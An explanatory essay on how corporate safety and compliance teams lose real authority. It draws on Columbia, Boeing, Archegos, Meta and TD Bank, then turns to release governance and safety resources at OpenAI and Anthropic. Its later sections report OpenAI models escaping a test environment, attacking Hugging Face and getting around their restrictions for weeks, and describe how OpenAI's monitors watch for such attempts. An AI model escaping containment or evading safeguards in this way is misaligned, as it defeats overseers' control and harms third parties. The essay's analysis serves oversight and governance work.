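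The pressure also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX that the representative had found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The law at least allowed the FAA to penalize such pressure, but the proposed fine, which also covered many other violations, was a small fraction of the price of one aircraft.

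### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts with Credit Suisse and other banks under which it gained or lost money as if it owned certain shares. Archegos had to deposit only part of the shares' value, known as the margin, to protect the bank if Archegos could not pay. A 20% margin covers the bank's losses until the shares have fallen by 20%, while a 7.5% margin covers only a 7.5% fall.

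In 2019 Archegos told Credit Suisse that a rival bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from about 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller share of a position as the shares rose. If the shares behind a $100 million swap rose to $150 million, the original $7.5 million covered only 5% of their value.

The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of directors after more than 80 interviews. Two teams at the bank monitored its client Archegos. One was part of the business that served Archegos, and after the team's head died in 2020, the business gave the job to a salesman who had covered Archegos for years. The other, credit risk management, was independent of the business and set one limit on "potential exposure"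 if Archegos defaulted and another on the bank's losses in a hypothetical market shock.

| When | What the numbers showed | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Shock losses of $828 million against a limit of $250 million | Discussed new margin rules, then let the discussions lapse |
| August–September 2020 | Potential exposure of almost $530 million against a limit of $20 million | Switched to a milder imagined shock, under which losses were still almost twice the limit |
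| January–February 2021 | A lower credit rating for Archegos and continued breaches | Raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |
| 8 March 2021 | Total positions of about $21 billion, four times the next-largest client's | Planned to ask for $250 million if talks stalled, but never collected it |
| 11–19 March 2021 | No reply from Archegos on stricter margins | Paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its gains, with approval from both risk teams |

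In 2020 a junior credit risk analyst warned his supervisor that the risk team inside the business was short of experienced staff and that "the team is run by a salesperson". His supervisor agreed, and they pressed that team to act. In February 2021 credit risk staff suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank ended up with $500 million, much of which it already held.

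The credit risk department's own leaders kept giving way, so nobody senior had to overrule it. They accepted the milder test and the higher limits, and the department itself warned that a sudden margin increase could permanently damage the relationship with the client. Paul, Weiss concluded that senior risk staff had not supported their junior colleagues with any urgency or set any deadlines for the business.

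The department also lacked information. In February 2021 the head of the risk team inside the business learned that applying Archegos's existing rules for ordinary share trading to its swaps would require an extra $3 billion. He asked for a gentler proposal, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored it. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that he told credit risk staff about the $3 billion figure. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this kind of withholding.

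A committee of senior executives discussed Archegos in September 2020 and March 2021. Under its rules, a case went to the head of the investment bank only if members could not agree on what to do, which meant that an objection staff dropped during a meeting would not be escalated. The risk staff accepted the business's plans, so the case went no higher. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the default.

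The bank's swap traders repeatedly declined to add certain shares at the existing margins. But the bank renewed other positions on the old terms, and never used its contractual right to demand more margin at three days' notice. The business regarded using that right as a "nuclear" option that might end the relationship with Archegos. Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

Credit Suisse punished 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. It also introduced minimum margins and strict deadlines for correcting breaches. The bank had commissioned the inquiry, so the report might have been too kind to it. *Risk.net*'s *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* notes that the report largely validated the bank's first response, but that British and American regulators also sharply criticised how the bank had run this business. The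 new controls were not tested for long, because Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in 2023 and UBS took it over.

### Meta's limit on lost advertising revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, placed a limit on its enforcement team before anyone raised an objection. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, based on internal documents. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' citation for this work and for reporting on Meta's AI chatbots, notes that the company had projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

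Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes Horwitz's finding that, in the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Fortune (2025) puts that limit at about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake, it could have removed less than 4% of that income before reaching the limit.

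The heater company could do the same by letting its safety lead delay any launch, as long as the delays cost no more than $50,000 a year. She would have a formal veto and might never be overruled, but she could not stop the November launch.

Other rules limited what Meta's staff could do. Fortune reports that Meta banned an advertiser for fraud only when it was at least 95% certain, and often let advertisers it was less sure about keep advertising, sometimes at higher prices. When enforcement staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, the company sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

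A team that worked on Chinese advertisers had more success at first. Reuters reports that the team cut scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, the team was asked to "pause" its work because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta then disbanded the team. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done, so the document is good evidence that senior managers stopped the work but weaker evidence of who made the decision.

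According to the documents, Meta also anticipated fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, much less than it earned from them. Sceptics of compliance expect companies to make this kind of calculation. One document recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, according to a reprint of the Reuters investigation in Gulf Times. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that this was company policy.

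Stone also told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If so, enforcement staff may have had more freedom than the documents suggest. But TechSpot reports that managers were told to work within "revenue guardrails", which sounds more like a limit than a forecast. Without the full documents, or a case in which the team exceeded the figure, outsiders can't tell how strictly Meta applied it.

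Meta said it had made progress. *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* quotes Stone as saying that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. TechSpot reports that Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from such ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and below 6% by 2027. The drop in reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that users had given up reporting them. The planned cuts are substantial, but their three-year schedule also shows how much of this revenue Meta was prepared to keep in the meantime.

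By the end of 2025, two US senators had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Meta (Carrier Management, 2025). The Meta case therefore rests on leaked documents and the company's replies, without the sworn evidence or interviews that support the other three cases.

### How the objections failed

| Case | Who saw the problem | What power they had | What happened to their objections |
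|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Photo analysts and engineers | They could recommend and request; the safety office had to sign before launch | Managers rejected the recommendation and the requests, and the safety office signed |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Some authorized representatives | They certified designs for the regulator | They raised concerns inside Boeing or stayed silent |
| Archegos | A credit risk analyst and his supervisor | Their department set the client's limits | Their seniors accepted delays and raised the limits |
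| Meta | Staff who vetted advertisers | They could act up to a revenue limit | The limit ruled out most action before anyone proposed it |

The safety and risk teams in these cases had more formal authority than the outcomes suggest. NASA's safety office, Boeing's representatives and Credit Suisse's credit risk department each controlled an approval or a limit that the business needed. They lacked the information, the independence or the support from their own superiors to use that authority. Simply requiring another signature would have changed little at Credit Suisse, where both risk teams approved the $2.4 billion in payments to Archegos. The bank owed Archegos that money, but the risk teams could have insisted that the bank demand more margin at the same time.

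The remedy depends on how the objection failed. When managers override engineers, as they did over the foam, it helps to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. When staff don't press an objection, a rule with a deadline can force a decision anyway. Credit Suisse could have frozen new trades with any client that had been in breach for 30 days unless the group's chief executive signed an exception. The Archegos case would then have gone to the chief executive in the summer of 2020, without any analyst having to persuade anyone.

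A limit set in advance is harder to notice, because it leaves few refusals or overrides to find. An auditor who reviewed only the proposals that Meta's enforcement staff made might conclude that managers usually agreed with them. The auditor would need to ask for the limit and compare it with the size of the problem. Budgets can have a similar effect, as when TD Bank held down spending on its anti-money-laundering controls.

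These cases provide little evidence of what happens when someone with a formal veto uses it. The photo analysts could only recommend, Credit Suisse's risk leaders gave way, and the Boeing representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not take them to the FAA. The closest example is the Boeing representative who found in 2023 or 2024 that an aircraft did not comply and then came under pressure to sign.

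### Why disasters are a biased sample

Disaster inquiries make safety and compliance staff look weaker than they are, because objections that managers act on seldom lead to an inquiry. Suppose staff across an industry raise 1,000 serious objections in a year, and managers act on 900 and override 100. Disasters follow five of the overridden objections and one of the other 900. Inquiries into the six disasters will find an overridden objection in five of them, or 83%, although managers overrode only 10% of all objections.

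In the same example, 95 overrides do no visible harm, and the public never hears about those either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found such an override from 1992. NASA's safety office was still worried about unexplained damage to a shuttle's wing two days before the next launch, and managers cleared the launch anyway. That mission returned safely. The board wrote about the episode only because it was searching old records after the loss of Columbia eleven years later.

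The investigators met a similar sampling problem in their own data. Five of the seven known losses of foam from that part of the tank had happened on Columbia, which at first looked like a pattern NASA should have noticed. But Columbia had carried suitable cameras more often than the other shuttles, so NASA had photographs of the area from 26 of its 28 flights and only 47 of the others' 85. The board concluded that this probably explained the coincidence. It explains only part of it, since foam was lost on 19% of Columbia's photographed flights and 4% of the others'. Still, leaving out the flights without photographs makes the relative gap much smaller. An inquiry into ignored warnings would similarly need to count the warnings that managers heeded.

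Hindsight also distorts these cases, because investigators know which warning was right and can pick it out from hundreds of others that came to nothing. By 2003 NASA was tracking more than 4,000 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. A manager who stopped every launch over any of these would never have launched a shuttle. This makes the managers' failure to single out the foam easier to understand, but it doesn't excuse the refusal to photograph the wing, which would have been a small effort given the risk.

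Comparisons with organisations that avoided disaster are therefore especially useful. The Columbia investigators looked at the US Navy's reactor programme, which kept technical decisions separate from cost and schedule and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies launches for the US Air Force. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the investigators chose these organisations because they had done well, which introduces the opposite bias. The rockets and missions may also have differed in other ways.

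The Archegos case offers a fairer comparison because several banks had the same client in the same week. Archegos told Credit Suisse's credit risk staff that its other banks charged higher margins and adjusted them as its positions changed. Bloomberg reports that Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Higher margins probably account for some of the difference, although some banks may also have sold their shares faster. It would be useful to know whether risk staff at those banks insisted on the higher margins against the wishes of their sales teams, but banks that avoid a large loss have little reason to commission a public report about it.

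## Whether the teams have the staff, money and access they need

A company can weaken a safety team by giving it more work than it has time to do, even if it never overrules the team. Suppose the heater company has four safety reviewers who each work 160 hours a month, or 640 hours in total. The company launches 30 new or modified products a month, and each takes 20 hours to review, so the reviews take 600 hours. If launches rise to 45 a month, the reviews take 900 hours. The team is then 260 hours short, which leaves almost a third of the work undone.

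How this affects their authority depends on the company's rule for late reviews. If every launch must wait for a signature, 13 launches miss their date in the first month and the queue grows by 13 each month after that. This makes the reviewers look powerful, but it also gives every division head a reason to ask the chief executive for a faster process. If a launch may go ahead when the reviewers haven't replied within ten days, about 13 products a month go on sale without a review, and no one has to overrule the reviewers for that to happen.

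The reviewers could instead spread their time evenly and give each launch about 14 hours. Suppose this cuts the number of heaters they can test from 200 to 142. If 1.5% of the thermostats stick, the chance that the test misses the fault rises from about 5% to about 12%. Every launch still has a signature, so an auditor who checked only signatures would find nothing wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewers keep their formal authority but lose real authority.

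### TD Bank's flat budgets

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy that included laundering money and failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. American law requires banks to have such a programme, with a responsible officer, staff training and independent audits. TD Bank had a qualified officer and written policies. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as accurate in its plea agreement, describes parts of the programme as "adequate on paper".

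The bank's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% over the same period. In 2019 the group's head of anti-money-laundering mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance in an email to the executive responsible for that budget, but the American budget stayed essentially flat.

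Banks also use software that checks transactions against rules for spotting money laundering. As in sanctions screening, somebody has to review the alerts, so every additional rule creates work. TD Bank's software ignored most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles payments such as wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left unmonitored 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. Many of these transactions were low-risk, so the figures don't measure how much crime the bank missed.

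Staff saw the gap and proposed ways to close it, without success:

- In 2012 they proposed rules for domestic transfers, and an executive in the bank's own anti-money-laundering group rejected the idea. Another employee raised the problem in 2019 and 2020.
- In 2015 the bank's regulator told it to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers. The bank started the work in 2016, stopped it for lack of resources, restarted it and stopped again, partly because of cost. It told the regulator in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the new rules were in development, but it never introduced them.
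- By the start of 2018 staff had effectively stopped testing whether the alert thresholds were right, because of limited resources and competing priorities. Over the next five years they tested one of about 40 rules.
- In August 2019 executives postponed a project on manual monitoring because they had "no capacity to do this". The bank never completed it.

The bank did extend two existing monitoring rules to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. The rules raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so the rules could detect almost nothing in that activity.

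The compliance leaders helped enforce the budget. Both the group's head of anti-money-laundering and the officer responsible for the American programme praised themselves in their self-assessments for keeping costs flat. The American officer had a formal mandate, but she needed the group head's approval for her annual budget and every hire, and she believed that technology was outside her control.

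Criminals noticed the weakness, and three networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, tried many banks and chose this one for most of his money because its rules were the most permissive. More compliance funding might not have stopped him, however. During 2020 the American officer regularly received reports that highlighted his network's unusual purchases of bank cheques. She didn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient.

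TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department about $1.89 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) puts the total across all American agencies at approximately $3 billion. That is about $300 million for each of the nearly ten years of misconduct, so the flat budget would have had to save more than that every year to pay for itself. Executives setting a budget in 2016 could not have known the eventual penalty, and a manager who expected to change jobs within three years had little reason to worry about it.

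The link between the budget and the failures is unusually well documented, because prosecutors obtained internal emails and interviewed employees. The budget is not the only explanation, as the group head blamed old technology for the lack of new rules. But while the bank waited for better software, it didn't set up effective manual checks, which would have needed staff.

### What compliance staff say about their resources

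Surveys show whether other companies have similar shortages, although most of the sponsors sell to compliance departments. Gaskin, the editorial director of the trade publisher Corporate Compliance Insights, describes its 2025 survey of compliance professionals. NAVEX's *2026 State of Risk & Compliance Report* (2026) and KPMG's *Feeling the pressure* (2026) cover larger surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | Answers about resources |
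|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskin | More than 300 compliance professionals | Trade news and advertising | 69% said their programme worked in practice; 27% said it had adequate resources |
| NAVEX | 1,179 managers and executives | Compliance software | 38% said their duties had grown without extra resources; 32% expected a budget increase of at least 10% |
| KPMG | 725 compliance chiefs at very large companies in eight countries | Compliance advice | 8% named their technology budget as a top challenge and 5% a shortage of talent; 33% named new rules |

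The Corporate Compliance Insights survey results imply that at least 42% of respondents believed their programme worked but did not say it had adequate resources. They may be coping well, or "works in practice" may mean only that the training runs and somebody answers the hotline. The heater reviewers who test 142 units instead of 200, for example, could honestly say that their programme works.

KPMG's low figures don't necessarily contradict this. KPMG asked about the top challenges of the next two years, and a compliance chief who is short of staff may worry more about a new law. The largest companies can also afford more specialists. NAVEX surveyed a broader group, including managers who only influence or know about compliance work. The internal problem this group mentioned most often was growing duties without extra resources. A 10% budget increase would not help much if the work grew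 by half.

Sponsors' interests may affect which findings they emphasise. May (2026), in *Are We Losing Ground?*, cites a survey by BarkerGilmore, a recruitment firm, in which 80% of chief compliance officers said that inadequate resources or staffing affected their performance. NAVEX, which sells software, stresses that larger teams do not consistently have better results. Companies that rated their programmes least mature averaged three risk and compliance staff, and 34% reported no compliance problems in the past two years. Those that rated their programmes most mature averaged 60 staff, and 41% reported no problems.

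That is a small improvement for twenty times the staff, but the comparison probably understates what the extra people achieve. Companies with mature programmes tend to be bigger, so they have more employees who might break a rule, and larger teams detect more violations. Respondents also rated their own programmes' maturity.

NAVEX also asked what had helped most in making the case for more money. Internal audits came first, at 49%, followed by new regulation or expected enforcement, at 45%. Only 25% mentioned evidence of failures. This somewhat supports the view that internal teams depend on outside pressure, since finance directors seem to be persuaded more often by regulation or expected enforcement than by the company's own failures.

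Access to senior people can partly make up for a small budget, because a team with few staff can still take its most serious objection to the board. May, who runs a compliance training company, argues that unfiltered access to the board and senior leaders matters more than a compliance officer's place on the organisation chart. Respondents to the Corporate Compliance Insights survey who reported to the legal department were more than twice as likely as others to call their reporting line ineffective, and one said that in a dispute "Legal wins by default".

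In NAVEX's survey, 54% of respondents said their board received regular updates on compliance, while 20% said it got involved mainly during crises or regulatory inquiries. Fifteen percent said senior leaders had impeded compliance staff. The last figure measures authority more directly than a budget does, but it probably misses cases like the heater company's, where reviewers can't finish their work even though nobody obstructs them.

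### People and computing power at OpenAI

Safety teams at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need computing power as well as people. They use it to test and monitor models and to study how to control them. The company could otherwise use the same chips to train its next product or serve customers.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on superalignment, its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The superalignment team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, also wrote publicly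 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and promises its safety team 20 of them, or 20%. If the company's total grows to 1,000 units, it can keep its promise while the team's share falls to 2%.

More information came out in 2026, when former and current insiders testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had told Rosie Campbell that it was going to dissolve her team, AGI Readiness. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. A reorganisation like this can reduce a company's capacity for safety work even if the company dismisses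 nobody.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), thevergetoday.pages.dev's copy of The Verge's trial coverage, he described teams that build safeguards, test models, train models to behave well, write the rules for their behaviour and carry out investigations. He also said that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research.

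The figure of 200 is hard to interpret because the coverage gives no total headcount and many of these people help build the product. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety work, but the company may never ask that engineer whether to release the model. The number of people who can examine a finished model before launch is probably much smaller.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

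OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the original version of its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, assigned much of that examination to the company's Preparedness team, which was to test models and forecast risks. The team reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical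 risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate risks. This could improve the work, since a biologist may judge a biological risk better than a generalist. But somebody still has to notice when two risks that look acceptable on their own are dangerous together, such as when a model is good at hacking and hides its mistakes. If Jain has the time and staff to do that, the team's name matters little. The public statements don't give the number of people doing this work or the time they have for each model.

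### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If a monitored test uses 1,000 hours of chip time, monitoring takes about another 200. Because some work isn't monitored, monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power, and the figure can't be compared with the 20% the company promised in 2023.

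The system uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

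When OpenAI's reviewers run out of time, the work is supposed to stop, whereas heaters can go on sale if the reviewers haven't replied in ten days. OpenAI's rule could still weaken if false alarms repeatedly interrupted expensive training, because managers would want fewer alerts. TD Bank's executives had approved threshold changes for high-risk countries only if the changes didn't increase the number of false alarms.

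OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It did not cover every run in which a model could use tools, and it did not cover the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. That is a failure of judgement, and there is no direct evidence that a shortage of computing power caused it. But when monitoring costs this much, a company has a reason to limit it to the models it already considers dangerous, which makes underestimating a model's abilities more serious.

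OpenAI also accepted delays. For two weeks it paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in August. OpenAI made these decisions after the attack, so they show that it would spend time and money on safety once the danger was obvious.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish comparable current figures for their total safety staff or the computing power they devote to safety, so outsiders can't rank them on resources. Headcounts would be less useful than knowing how many days reviewers had with the final version of each model, how many people tested it, and which requests for staff or computing power the company refused.

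### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Automation is another way to deal with too many launches. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that check new features for privacy and other risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes before they reached users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements.

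Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex problems. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation meant it needed fewer people there.

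A similar system could help the heater company. Its four reviewers don't have time for 13 of its 45 launches, so if they choose which to review at random, a dangerous product has a 29% chance of escaping review. A questionnaire that sent 90% of the dangerous products to a human would cut that chance to 10%. If it approved 40 of the 45 launches automatically, the reviewers could also spend up to 128 hours on each of the other five.

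But the division that wants to launch the heater would also answer the questionnaire. It might leave out the three sticking thermostats, or might not have tested enough units to find them, and the software would then approve the heater immediately. If the company used the automation to cut the team from four reviewers to one, the remaining reviewer would have little time to look for such omissions.

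The company could use some of the hours it saved to check the software. Each month the reviewers would pick ten of the 40 automatically approved launches at random and review them fully, which would take 200 hours. If they found a serious fault in one of the ten, they should expect about three more among the other 30, although a sample that small gives only a rough estimate.

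## Who can stop a model release at the leading AI developers

Even with plenty of time and computing power, safety reviewers may only be able to make a recommendation. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, although a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but now treats pausing as an option. Other large developers have published less about who makes the final decision.

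### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A "High" ability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a "Critical" ability could create an unprecedented one.

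Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model on 1 March, and the model may be able to break into well-protected computers.

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. It can ask for deeper testing first, for example by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one and the risk that remains.
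4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The SAG is on the second rung of the ladder, mandatory consultation, but its position there is insecure. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the SAG cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A chair who objects to one release may no longer be chair when the next model is ready.

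The SAG does have the final say on whether a release falls under the framework when that is unclear. This is useful because an OpenAI product manager who called a powerful new model a minor update, as the heater company might call a launch a "customer trial", would have to convince the SAG.

The SAG may also have more real authority than its formal position suggests. A chief executive can't personally check every test result, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior will often follow a trusted specialist. Overriding the group would also leave a record, because OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. But the chief executive also has the final say on changes to the framework, after hearing the SAG's view, so leadership could remove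 these protections.

### The committee that can halt a release

The SSC has much more power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for a set of concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment by staff of two advocacy groups, counts 20 of them. Five bear directly on releases:

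- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC oversees how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models.
- The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting a release.
- The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can observe its meetings.
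- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

The SSC is on the fifth rung because it can halt a release and the chief executive can't override it. It falls short of the sixth because no law requires the committee's signature before OpenAI releases a model, whereas European law requires a signature before a company releases a batch of medicine. However, OpenAI made these promises to two state attorneys general, so management can't withdraw them as easily as it can change the SAG's rules. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had used its power to delay models.

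Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how far the SSC's power extends. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements provide for a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count. If the SSC only has a right to intervene, rather than having to approve every release, a model goes out unless the committee notices a problem in time. Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models in testimony, which suggests that the SSC at least sees them before release.

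The committee's independence is also open to doubt, because the nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. A director on both boards who votes to halt a model is voting to delay revenue at a company they help run. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

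OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not done so. That month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). His appointment appears to meet the requirement because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

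Christiano is unlikely to approve model releases without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

Lack of staff may limit the SSC more than lack of independence. Its members are part-time directors. If four members each gave the committee two days a month, they would have 64 hours a month between them to examine very complicated products, a tenth of what the heater company's four reviewers have. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures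 safety".

If so, the committee relies on OpenAI for nearly everything it knows about a model. NASA's safety office depended on the shuttle programme in a similar way before the loss of Columbia. OpenAI's support agreement with the nonprofit is not public, so the committee may have more help than critics can see. Kolter testified that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. But outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee that OpenAI's models had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

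### A rewrite that has not appeared

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that the framework does not specify these safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyber ability before it had finished rewriting its safety framework. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and its *Safety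 overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, under the existing framework.

OpenAI has since published *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), which covers controls on models during research, internal use and public release. But by early December it did not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

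OpenAI released Astra with safeguards. It used isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and added monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised these measures when it needed them. Regardless of how good the measures were, improvising them weakened OpenAI's reviewers, because a SAG member who thought them inadequate had no published Critical standard to cite and had to argue from judgement against a company that wanted to release its best model.

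### Anthropic's optional pause

When Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it accepted that it would have to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 2.2, from May 2025, gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant training and release decisions, which is required sign-off, the third rung. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he was not independent of the business.

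Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust can choose some of the company's directors, and its influence over a release came mostly through them.

Version 3.0 replaced much of this policy on 24 February 2026. It introduced public roadmaps of safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all of the company's deployed models. It also dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has criticised the company for dropping them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

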